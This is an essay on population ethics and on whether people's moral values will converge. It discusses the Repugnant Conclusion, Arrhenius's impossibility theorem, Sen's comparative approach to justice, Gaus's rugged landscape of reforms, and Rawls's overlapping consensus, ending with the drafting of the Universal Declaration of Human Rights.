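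If population C is better than B and B is better than A, then C must be better than A, even if everyone in A has a wonderful life and nobody in C has a life much better than one barely worth living. With larger populations, the same reasoning leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, states it as the claim that for any population whose members all have the same very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is very low but still positive.

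The total view simply accepts that C is best. The average view rejects the step from A to B, because the average falls from 100 to about 2. A critical-level view can reject the same step. If its threshold is *c*, moving from A to B changes the value by

10 + 1,000 × (1 − *c*),

which is negative whenever *c* is above 1.01.

But this response has a drawback. If *c* is 5, adding 1,000 people at welfare 3 counts as a loss of 2,000, whereas adding ten people in agony, at −100, counts as a loss of only 1,050. The view therefore implies that it would be better to create the ten lives of agony than the thousand lives worth living.

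Someone could instead reject the step from B to C and hold that a few excellent lives matter more than modest gains for a hundred times as many people. They could also deny that "better than" is transitive, but then they could not measure the value of futures on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future.

### An impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer theory would avoid all these costs. Arrhenius proved that no theory can satisfy the following five conditions, which he thinks are very hard to deny:

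- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- Non-extreme priority: for some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living matters at least as much as a slight improvement in one other life.
- Non-elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
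- Weak non-sadism: for some number of bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many of those there are.
- Weak quality addition: for some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The total view violates the last condition. Ten lives at 100 add 1,000 units, while ten lives at −100 and 2,001 lives at 1 add 1,001, so the second outcome counts as better. On this view, enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. A critical-level view violates the condition against sadism, as in the example above.

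The theorem does not assume that all populations are comparable, so a theory that leaves some unranked must still give up one of the conditions. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) contains an earlier result with the same structure. It shows that any theory based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three implications that are hard to believe.

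Carlson (2015) reports in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that Arrhenius is inclined to conclude that no satisfactory theory exists. Simon Knutsson disagrees. He thinks satisfactory answers exist, and that people reject them because of background beliefs, such as the belief that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. Another response is to question the impossibility proof's assumption that a finite number of slight reductions can turn an excellent life into a terrible one. If some goods are so important that no amount of lesser goods can match them, this assumption is false and the proof fails.

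The theorem shows that no theory can keep all five beliefs, but a correct theory may still exist, because one of the beliefs may be false. Similarly, around 1900, Bertrand Russell showed that an obvious-looking principle about sets led to a contradiction. Mathematicians gave up the principle and mostly agreed on a replacement, but they could test the candidates by whether the rest of mathematics still worked. Ethics has no comparable test, so two careful people who understand the theorem may give up different beliefs, and would then want very different futures.

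### Why people might come to agree

Parfit nevertheless became one of the best-known defenders of the view that moral theories are converging. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compared three traditions that most philosophers treat as rivals. Followers of Immanuel Kant ask which principles everyone could rationally choose as universal laws. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that the best versions of these theories support the same principles, and that their defenders had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. In a reply printed with the book, the philosopher Susan Wolf doubted that the three traditions were approaching a single moral theory.

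Even if Parfit's combined theory is right about which acts are wrong, we need a theory of value to apply it, because it doesn't specify what it is for things to go best. In *Reasons and Persons* he had looked for a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and other unwelcome results, and admitted he hadn't found it. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, a 2020 chapter, reports that philosophers still widely regard the central questions he raised there as open.

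The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, bases his case for moral agreement on history. Sceptics often argue that our moral beliefs come from emotion, culture and natural selection, which would have given us these beliefs whether or not they were true. Huemer replies that such explanations cannot account for why values around the world have moved towards liberalism over the centuries. He defines liberalism as treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals, and opposing needless violence and coercion. He thinks the best explanation for the shift is that liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this.

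Huemer's evidence includes the fall in Europe's murder rate, from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also points to slavery, which is now illegal in every country, though Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves. Governments across Europe and most of the world have abolished torture as a method of investigation. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards. Huemer allows that a society may need centuries to make such moral discoveries.

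The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about a hundred countries since 1981, provides some evidence for the same conclusion. As Forethought summarises it, people in countries that industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy tend to become less traditional and to care more about self-expression. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago.

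### Signs of divergence

Social scientists used the same survey to test whether countries' values are becoming more alike, and found that they are growing further apart. They studied 76 countries that had taken part at least twice between 1981 and 2022, with 406,185 respondents, and 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

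Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. Between Australia's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49%.

Growing richer did not make countries alike either. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* reports a possible explanation from Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago, who thinks that economic growth gives people the means to express their own culture's values more fully. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) found that parts of Europe also grew further apart on these values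 from 1990 to 2014.

These findings weaken Huemer's argument less than they seem to. Hong Kong moved in the same direction as Canada, only more slowly. Countries diverged most on questions about sex, family and dying, whereas his best evidence concerns slavery, torture and killing. The divergence also slowed. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the researchers found no clear change after that. Forty years is also short compared with the centuries Huemer describes. But the findings give little support to the idea that trade, wealth and education will bring the world to a single set of values, since neighbouring countries have grown more alike while the world as a whole has not.

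### Other explanations of moral change

A worldwide trend towards liberal values would not show that people are discovering moral truths. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that the trend exists but argues that it fits better with moral antirealism. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three ways it could have arisen without any such discovery.

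Liberal values may have spread through historical accident. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, or if Germany had won the Second World War, different values might have spread, and people would now call that progress. Liberal values may instead have spread because liberal societies did better economically, in which case the trend could end once machines do most of the work and human labour is worth little. Or countries may have adopted similar values because this made trade easier and war less likely.

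Outside pressure explains some of the changes. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pushed them to. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. When one country copies or obeys another, its new law is not independent evidence that the law is right. The worldwide abolition of slavery therefore supports Huemer much less than it would if each country had decided on its own.

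Our judgement of the past is also biased, because our values come from the process we are judging, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. People with other values could judge the same history less favourably. Someone who holds the total view might regard smaller families as an enormous loss. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, as they did for most of the nineteenth century, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy. Someone who cares about animals could point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900.

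Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the methods that brought progress in the past may not work for the moral problems that remain. Enslaved people, women and ethnic minorities could protest, strike and argue for their rights, but chickens can't, and neither can people who will exist only if somebody creates them. Digital beings might not protest either, because engineers could design them never to complain.

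### Agreeing on the good and wanting it

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that moral agreement would produce a near-best future by itself only if most people with power share a moral view, the view is accurate, and those people care enough to act on it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Readers of early drafts often expected it, and some thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what is valuable and pursue it.

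Many people who want to do good would not meet the last requirement. Suppose Alice and Ben both give to the poor. Alice gives because she cares about poverty, and would continue even if she learned that something else would do more good. Ben gives because he thinks it does the most good, and would switch if he found that he was wrong. Philosophers say that Alice promotes the good *de re*, meaning the particular thing she takes to be good, while Ben promotes it *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good. Convergence requires people like Ben, because Alice might follow every step of an argument about the best future and still see no reason to change her plans.

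Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people are more like Alice. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may believe that after thousands of years of reflection they would rather spend the money on strangers, but they will probably still buy the present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and rarely ask to be told that their values are mistaken. People could use very capable AI advisers in the same way.

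Wealth might help, because people who already have everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as wanting to own more and more galaxies or to have grander monuments than a rival. Today's billionaires have about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

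### Whether reflection brings people together

Most people have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement may be poor evidence of where more reflection would lead them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same place. After ten metres the walkers must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart, even if they set off in only slightly different directions.

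They also picture reflection as a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction. If two people each take *n* steps of one unit, the average squared distance between them is 2*n*, so they are typically about √(2*n*) units apart. That is 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

In the random walk, nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. Suppose instead that before each step they went a tenth of the way back towards a shared fixed point, as people might if the arguments for the correct view were a little stronger than the rest. They would then typically stay only about three units apart, however long they walked. Whether reflection brings people together therefore depends on whether such a pull exists, which the random walk can't show because it excludes one by assumption.

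If moral realism is true, people's moral views could converge because there would be a truth to find. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think this truth would probably strike most people as strange, and might demand things they do not want. How people would respond depends on how moral beliefs affect motivation, and philosophers are almost evenly divided about this. In the PhilPapers Survey, 41% favoured internalism, the view that sincerely believing an act to be wrong gives a person at least some motivation to avoid it, and 39% favoured externalism, which denies this. If internalism is true, people can protect their present desires by refusing to learn what morality requires, as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. If externalism is true, they can learn what morality requires and still have no motivation to do it.

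People do sometimes act on unwelcome moral arguments. The philosopher Peter Singer has persuaded many readers to stop eating meat or to give away part of their income. But they remain a small minority, and convergence alone would be enough only if most people with power also acted on such arguments.

Antirealism greatly narrows the gap between morality and motivation, because what is good depends on what people want or would want. But it also removes the main reason to expect agreement. On the simplest version, the good is whatever a person now prefers, and people prefer different things. Appealing to ideal reflection does not remove the problem. If one method of reflection were objectively correct, that would itself be the kind of objective truth antirealists are suspicious of. If everyone chooses their own method, they may reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake.

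Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection leaves open a great many choices, which they call "free parameters". Two people could both become hedonists who want as much pleasure as possible and still disagree about what counts as pleasure, which experiences are best and what kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. People who value several things must also decide how to weigh them against each other. There are also choices about how to reflect, such as how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

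If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent ethical questions, they would agree on all of them only about 12% of the time. The questions are unlikely to be independent, and people with human brains and a shared culture may agree more often. How much their disagreements would matter depends on the theory of value. On an easygoing view, people could differ on several questions and still consider each other's futures mostly great, whereas on a fussy view a single difference could lose nearly all of a future's value.

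### Acting as if agreement is possible

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. Some arguments in Forethought's essay raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. Much of the remaining hope depends on bargaining between people with different values.

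The estimate is an average over many possible futures, so it doesn't mean that a typical future would achieve 5% to 10% of its potential. A 7% chance of a best feasible future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing would also have an expected value of about 7%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the idea that you should gain as much power as you can if few people will ever share your values. They compare two possibilities. Either beings with different starting points almost never come to agree, or a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would agree under good conditions. They find it less plausible that humans would agree only with each other, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to one narrow target. If humans do converge, the cause is probably something that would also affect other minds, such as the strength of the arguments.

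Suppose first that there is almost no convergence. You start with a billionth of the world's power, and the future would be worth 0.00000001 on a scale where 1 is its value if you controlled everything. If you multiply your power by a hundred over your lifetime, the future's value rises to 0.000001, a gain of about one millionth.

Now suppose that broad convergence is possible, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving future would be worth 0.1 on average. Raising the chance of survival by just one in 100,000 is worth

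0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

which is also one millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a person who devotes their life to the problem can do better than that. They conclude that we should act mainly on the assumption that broad convergence is possible, because our efforts would then achieve more.

MacAskill also has a more personal reason, which he admits is much more debatable. He expects that without convergence, reflection would leave him with fairly ordinary values, and that he would care less about what happened to distant galaxies.

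The comparison depends on how likely convergence is. Someone who thinks non-convergence is a hundred times as likely as convergence would need to raise the chance of survival by more than one in a thousand before the second plan was better. The argument is also only a reason to give more weight to the possibility that people might converge, and not evidence that they will.

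## Comparing futures without knowing the best one

Even if people never agree about the best future, they may still agree that some futures are better than others. A hedonist and someone who values friendship above pleasure, for example, would both prefer a world without malaria to the present one. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that comparisons like this are enough for deciding what to do. If he is right, people could keep improving the world without settling which theory of value is correct.

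### Two paintings and two mountains

The argument comes from Sen's 2008 lecture *The Idea of Justice* and his 2009 book of the same title. He complained that most political philosophers ask what a perfectly just society would be like and say little about comparing imperfect ones. He gave the example of the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance. If everyone there got insurance but all the country's other problems remained, it would still fall short of perfect justice, so a theory that only separates just societies from unjust ones would not show the improvement.

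Sen claims that a description of the perfect society is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking real options. It is unnecessary because a comparison between two things doesn't normally depend on a third. We can argue about whether a Picasso is better than a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture. It is insufficient because even being certain that the Mona Lisa is the best painting wouldn't help us choose between those two. As Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, Sen wants people to remove the injustices they can recognise instead of pursuing perfect justice.

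A description of the perfect society also isn't enough to rank imperfect ones. A society can depart from the ideal in many ways, and the ideal doesn't determine how much each departure matters. If the perfect society has both free speech and a fair distribution of income, we still don't know whether censorship is worse than poverty. A society that is closer to the ideal can even be worse. Sen points out that someone who prefers red wine to white may like either of them better than a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

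A review in the French magazine La Vie des idées objects that everyone agrees how to measure a mountain, whereas choosing the measure is part of the problem in a theory of justice. The objection is even stronger for the far future, because hedonists and their critics disagree about what makes one future better than another. Sen's argument shows that we can compare futures without knowing the best one, but not that we can compare them without a view about what makes one better. Anyone who has such a view can apply it directly to the available options.

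Comparing two options also can't reveal how far both fall short. Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high and Mount McKinley is 6,190, so McKinley is higher. But someone has to measure Everest to find out that they reach 67% and 70% of the greatest height on Earth. The claim that few futures are mostly great is about fractions of this kind. People who only compared the options in front of them might improve the world for centuries without discovering how much more was possible. This is one reason to keep some interest in ideals. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, rejects Sen's claim that ideals are redundant but agrees that philosophers should change their priorities.

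### Rankings with gaps

Sen doesn't expect anyone to rank every pair of options. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that a ranking with gaps can still guide our choices, provided that we stop insisting on finding the best option. He distinguishes two properties:

- An option is *optimal*, or best, if it is at least as good as every other option.
- An option is *maximal* if no other option is better.

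Every optimal option is maximal, but an option can be maximal without being optimal. Take three futures. In the first, people lead rich human lives. In the second, happiness machines fill the same star systems. In the third, people lead the same rich lives but suffer from a painful disease that they could easily cure. Suppose you judge the third future worse than both of the others but, however hard you think, can't conclude that either of the first two is at least as good as the other. Then no future is optimal, but the first two are both maximal. You have good reason to reject the future with the disease, and you can reasonably choose either of the others.

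A gap in a ranking is different from a tie. If rich lives and happiness machines were equally good, any small improvement to the rich lives, such as slightly better music, would make them the better option. If you still couldn't rank the two futures after the improvement, you can't have thought they were equal.

In Sen's own example, a terrorist group threatens both to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to murder a thousand people elsewhere. A man called Ashraf can prevent only one of these. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as well as anyone can and still be unable to rank the two losses, while being sure that either would be better than the destruction of all of Iraq.

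Sen calls a gap *assertive* if we have concluded that two options have no ranking, and *tentative* if more information or thought might still close it. Even a tentative gap need not prevent a choice. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better, although eating either would save it. But the donkey had to eat soon. If humanity can safely wait, and the gap between rich lives and happiness machines is tentative, then filling the galaxy with either of them now would throw away the chance to find out which is better.

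### Whether all good things can exist together

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, gave a reason to expect that some gaps are permanent. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he described a belief he had found in philosophers from Plato onwards, that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin began to doubt this when he read Machiavelli, who thought that no state could combine the proud public virtues of ancient Rome with Christian humility.

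Berlin gave many other examples. Complete liberty for the powerful is incompatible with a decent life for the weak. Strict justice can leave no room for mercy, and a society that plans everything carefully has little place for spontaneity. He concluded that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together," and he thought the conflict lay in the goods themselves, so better institutions could not remove it. A perfect society containing all of them would therefore be incoherent as well as unattainable. He also thought the idea of such a society was dangerous, because people who believe they know how to make humanity happy for ever will accept any sacrifice to achieve it. He recommended compromise, with avoiding extreme suffering as the first priority.

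Berlin's argument rules out a future that contains every good in full, but there could still be a best future. One compromise between liberty and equality might be better than all the others, and MacAskill's best feasible future could be such a compromise. Some conflicts would also be less severe in a very large civilisation. A society devoted to contemplation and one devoted to adventure could occupy different star systems, though they would still compete for resources. To conclude that no future is best, we have to also assume that some compromises are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good.

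The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. They don't seem equally creative either, because a very slightly more creative Mozart would still not clearly surpass Michelangelo. But Mozart was certainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. If that sculptor improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, no single step would seem big enough to make him impossible to compare with Mozart, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. She calls them "on a par", and her *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

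*Parity and Comparability* questions whether Chang has shown that such items are comparable. Reasoning by tiny steps can go wrong. For example, a heap of sand eventually stops being a heap if we keep removing grains, even though no single removal seems to make the difference.

*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents a value such as creativity as a list of numbers, one for each of its dimensions. The simplest way to rank such lists is to count one future as better than another only if it scores higher in every dimension, but this leaves many pairs of futures unranked. If we gave 1,000 futures random and independent scores in two dimensions, an average of seven or eight would be maximal, meaning that no other future was better. In five dimensions, the average would be about 157. A future could be maximal just because it had more art than any other, even if its people were miserable.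 A sensible ranking has to let large gains in one dimension outweigh small losses in another, which also lets us rank many of the pairs that the simplest method can't.

If Berlin and Chang are right, the search for one best future is mistaken, and MacAskill's numerical scale is in doubt too. But the concern that led him to construct it remains. There could be many maximal futures, and far more that are worse than at least one of them. A civilisation that settled for one of these worse futures would have lost something valuable, even if nobody could say exactly how much.

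### When every single step looks worse

People who improve things one step at a time can also get stuck. Suppose a society is considering two reforms. It scores 5 with neither, 3 with only the first, 4 with only the second, and 10 with both. Either reform makes things worse on its own, so a society that takes only steps that look like improvements will stay at 5.

Sen could reply that the comparisons themselves are sound. Anyone who compares having both reforms with having neither can see that 10 is more than 5, without knowing whether 10 is the highest possible score. The society gets stuck because it considers only one change at a time. People do this because it leaves far fewer options to examine. With 20 possible reforms, there are only 20 single changes, but there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

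Economists have known about this problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of the second best. They showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the others may make it less efficient.

Consider a factory that pollutes. Each unit of its product costs 2 to make and does 3 worth of damage through pollution, and buyers will take 10 − *P* units at a price of *P*. If the factory makes *Q* units, society gains

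10*Q* − *Q*²/2 − 5*Q* = 5*Q* − *Q*²/2,

which is what the product is worth to buyers minus the costs of production and pollution. One possible reform is to replace the monopoly that owns the factory with competing firms, which would push the price down to the firms' costs. The other is to tax each unit by 3, so that whoever makes it pays for the damage.

| Arrangement | Units made | Gain to society |
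|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | 12 |
| Competition, no tax | 8 | 8 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Competition with the tax | 5 | 12.5 |

The monopoly keeps its price high and sells less, which happens to limit the pollution. The two reforms do good only together, because competition alone would double the output and the damage, and the tax alone would make an overpriced product even more expensive.

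Second-best cases are a problem for idealists as well as for people who improve things step by step, because a society can become worse off by moving closer to the ideal. Competition is part of the best arrangement for the factory, but introducing it without the tax makes society worse off.

### Gaus's rugged landscape

In a 2010 article, the philosopher A. John Simmons defended *ideal theory*, the study of what a perfectly just society would be like. He thinks we need such a theory to give us a long-term target. Suppose that societies are points in a mountain range, and that higher points are more just. A walker who wants to reach the highest peak shouldn't simply go uphill, because the easiest way up may lead to a lower peak and away from the highest one. A society at height 5 would have good reason to accept a temporary fall to 3 only if it knew about a peak at 10. Simmons also thinks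 that each step towards the target must be morally permissible.

The Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* raises the same worry about Sen's mountain analogy. We may be able to tell which way is up without knowing where Everest is, but we have no reason to assume we are already on a tall mountain.

Gerald Gaus accepted that societies can get stuck in this way, but he was much more sceptical about ideals. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he pictured possible societies as points in a landscape, where similar societies are close together and more just ones are higher. The more institutions affect one another, the more rugged the landscape is. If every reform had the same effect whatever else was in place, there would be only one peak, and people could reach it by always going uphill.

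At the other extreme, every combination of reforms would have a score unrelated to the rest. With *N* possible reforms, each combination has *N* neighbours that differ from it by a single reform, so it has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The expected number of peaks is then

2^*N* / (*N* + 1),

which is almost 50,000 for 20 reforms. A society that always went uphill would very probably stop at one of the lower peaks. But knowing the ideal would hardly help it find a route, because a society one reform away from the best would be no better, on average, than any other. As a guide to the next step, an ideal is useful only between these extremes, where people can get stuck but a society's neighbours still reveal something about it.

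Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, calls the resulting dilemma "The Choice". When institutions interact in the ways he describes, people will almost certainly have to choose between improving justice locally and pursuing the ideal. They can be fairly confident about the local improvements, which may be large, but much less confident about the ideal, because they know far more about societies like their own than about very different ones. People have lived in similar societies, or can try a small change and see what happens. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has found that even very good political forecasts do little better than chance much more than five or ten years ahead.

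Bringing in people with other perspectives helps only up to a point. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains that when the members of a society all think alike, they can imagine few alternatives to its present arrangements. Members of a more diverse society can imagine more, but they disagree about what they are looking for.

Suppose a safe local reform would raise a society's score from 5 to 7, while a programme aimed at the ideal would lead to either 10 or 3. The programme has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is more than 4 in 7, or about 57%. It is hard to be that confident about a society unlike any that has existed. Karl Popper also warned that people pursuing a distant goal may learn enough along the way to want a different one, and find that they have moved further from it. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny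 of the Ideal*, sums up Gaus's advice as climbing to the top of whatever mountain you are on, meaning to keep making local improvements.

Gaus's critics reply that people often don't face The Choice. A single reform can both relieve an injustice now and lead towards an ideal, and people often come to imagine a just society while working on the injustices around them. Wiens (2017) warns more generally that a metaphor can hide parts of a subject if we let it define the whole. The landscape metaphor does this by giving every society a definite height. If Berlin and Chang are right, some societies are neither higher nor lower than others, nor at the same height.

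### When comparison is enough

How much people need to know about distant peaks depends largely on whether they can undo their steps. Suppose the society at 5 introduces the first reform and spends ten years at 3. It then tries the second reform, which has a chance *p* of succeeding and bringing it to 10. Over a century, leaving things alone would be worth 5 × 100, or 500. If failure leaves the society stuck at 3, the attempt is worth

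3 × 10 + 90 × (10*p* + 3(1 − *p*)) = 300 + 630*p*,

which is more than 500 only if the chance of success is above 32%. If the society can go back to 5 after a failure, a chance of about 5% is enough. People who can reverse their decisions can afford to discover what lies beyond the next valley by going there.

Comparison also works well on smooth terrain, where good things help one another or at least don't interfere. Curing malaria is an improvement under almost any constitution and is unlikely to make later reforms harder. Because people predict the distant future badly, *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) suggests that reformers might do more good by making institutions "better at getting better" than by following a blueprint.

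Choices about the far future can lack both of these advantages. If a civilisation permanently divided up the galaxies, it could not try another rule later, and the futures it was choosing between would be unlike any known society. As Sen argues, people could still choose between two rules without identifying the best possible use of the galaxies, but they would have to know which rule would lead to the better future. If one rule led to rich human lives and the other to happiness machines, the answer would depend on which theory of wellbeing was correct. People would then need to settle much of the dispute about value that Sen's comparisons usually let them avoid.

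## Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

A civilisation that had to choose between bliss and rich human lives would need to know which was better. But people settle many practical questions while disagreeing about value. A Catholic, a hedonist and a follower of Kant can all vote for a law against torture. Some political philosophers and legal scholars think a society can go on like this indefinitely, because its members need to agree only on rules, judgements or next steps, not on a single theory.

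### One rule, several reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can hold together when its citizens disagree about the meaning and purpose of life. He thought this disagreement was permanent, because free people will keep reaching different views and only an oppressive government could make them all hold the same one. Citizens can still form an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls compared the principles to theorems that follow from different sets of premises.

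He gave an example with three groups, all of which support freedom of conscience and the other basic liberties. The first group is religious, and its understanding of faith requires toleration. The second follows a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or John Stuart Mill's. The third has no wider theory but thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

To make such agreement possible, Rawls limited his principles of justice to a society's main institutions and left aside personal ideals. He based the principles on ideas already familiar in a democracy, such as that citizens are free and equal, and they do not assume that moral realism is true or false. Rawls also thought that agreement on principles is worthless unless people agree on how to apply them, so citizens need shared rules of evidence. He suggested relying on common sense and the uncontroversial results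 of science.

An overlapping consensus differs from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it suits them, because it would last even if one side grew strong enough to get its way. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was only because neither could win, and toleration would have ended as soon as one side could. In Rawls's example, all three groups would keep supporting the basic liberties even if one of them came to dominate.

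Rawls doubted that utilitarians could pass this test, because restricting some people's liberties might turn out to be the best way to maximise total welfare. He still hoped that they could find a version of their theory that supported the liberties as a means to the greatest welfare.

His principles also provide no way to judge between rival ideas of a good life. In an ordinary democracy this is an advantage, because monks and gamblers can share a city without agreeing on how to live. It is less helpful when a civilisation decides what kinds of minds to create, because the beings who will live with the decision don't exist yet and can't make it themselves.

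### Settling the case and leaving the theory open

Rawls looked for agreement at a more abstract level when a conflict was deep. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, instead recommended moving to something more particular when an abstraction is in dispute. Judges can agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for the decision, without agreeing on any fundamental principle.

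The philosopher Amy Berg gives the example of endangered species in *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (2019). People can agree to protect them while disagreeing about whether to do so for the sake of humans, the animals or the whole environment. Their agreement is enough to justify setting up nature reserves and punishing poachers.

Berg lists four advantages that Sunstein sees in such agreements. Society is more stable, and people respect one another more easily, when they don't reopen their deepest disputes at every decision. Those who lose a decision lose less, because nobody has declared their whole outlook false and they may win the next one. And people can change their minds more easily than if they had committed to a complete theory.

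Berg extends the method to long-term goals. She accepts Sen's point that people won't agree on a complete picture of the ideal society, but she thinks a society with no long-term goal can get stuck, for example when two reforms help only if both are made. She proposes an incomplete ideal. People first list features that nearly everyone would want in a good society. Then they check how those features would affect one another, work out a morally acceptable route to them, and revise the list as they learn.

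Even a mistaken item on the list can be useful. In the 1990s, Americans probably could not have agreed that an ideal society would have same-sex marriage, but they might have agreed on civil unions. Berg no longer considers civil unions ideal but thinks they were a reasonable step towards marriage equality.

Berg cites American opinion polls as evidence that people agree on more than they think. Among Republicans, 88% supported Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, as did 78% of Democrats. Some polls found that many parts of Barack Obama's health care law were more popular than the law itself, which suggests that people were reacting to its political label.

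The method leaves gaps, and Berg admits that only theory can fill some of them. In 1896 the US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under the doctrine of "separate but equal", and in 1954 it rejected that doctrine for public schools. Judges could get part of the way to the later decision by pointing out that separate facilities had never been equal in practice. But deciding whether segregation would be wrong even with equal facilities would require a view about what equality means. Partial agreement reduces how much moral theory people have to settle, but they may still need some for the hardest questions.

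### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The best-known example of agreement without shared reasons is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted on 10 December 1948. Two years earlier, the UN had set up an eighteen-member Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, to produce an international bill of rights. Nobody had decided which moral or religious principles the bill would be based on.

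Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, believed that the world could overcome its divisions only by developing a common philosophy. The anthropologist Mark Goodale writes in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) that in March and April 1947, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 copies of a survey on the philosophical basis of human rights to institutions and prominent individuals around the world.

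About sixty replies arrived, and they shared no common philosophy. One contributor wrote about Confucian ideas of rights and another about Hindu ones. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that critics had destroyed the theory of natural and inalienable rights. The British poet and critic Herbert Read doubted that universal rights existed, and thought it futile to discuss them until people found a cure for aggression.

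A committee of experts studied the replies in Paris that June and sent its conclusions to Roosevelt's commission. When the commission considered them in December, most of its members had apparently never heard of the survey, and some were angry. The commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against sending the report to member states or using it in drafting the Declaration. A year later the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

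The delegates also left the source of human rights open in the text. Brazil had proposed describing human beings as created in the image of God, and an earlier draft had traced their reason and conscience to nature. Neither idea appears in the final version of Article 1.

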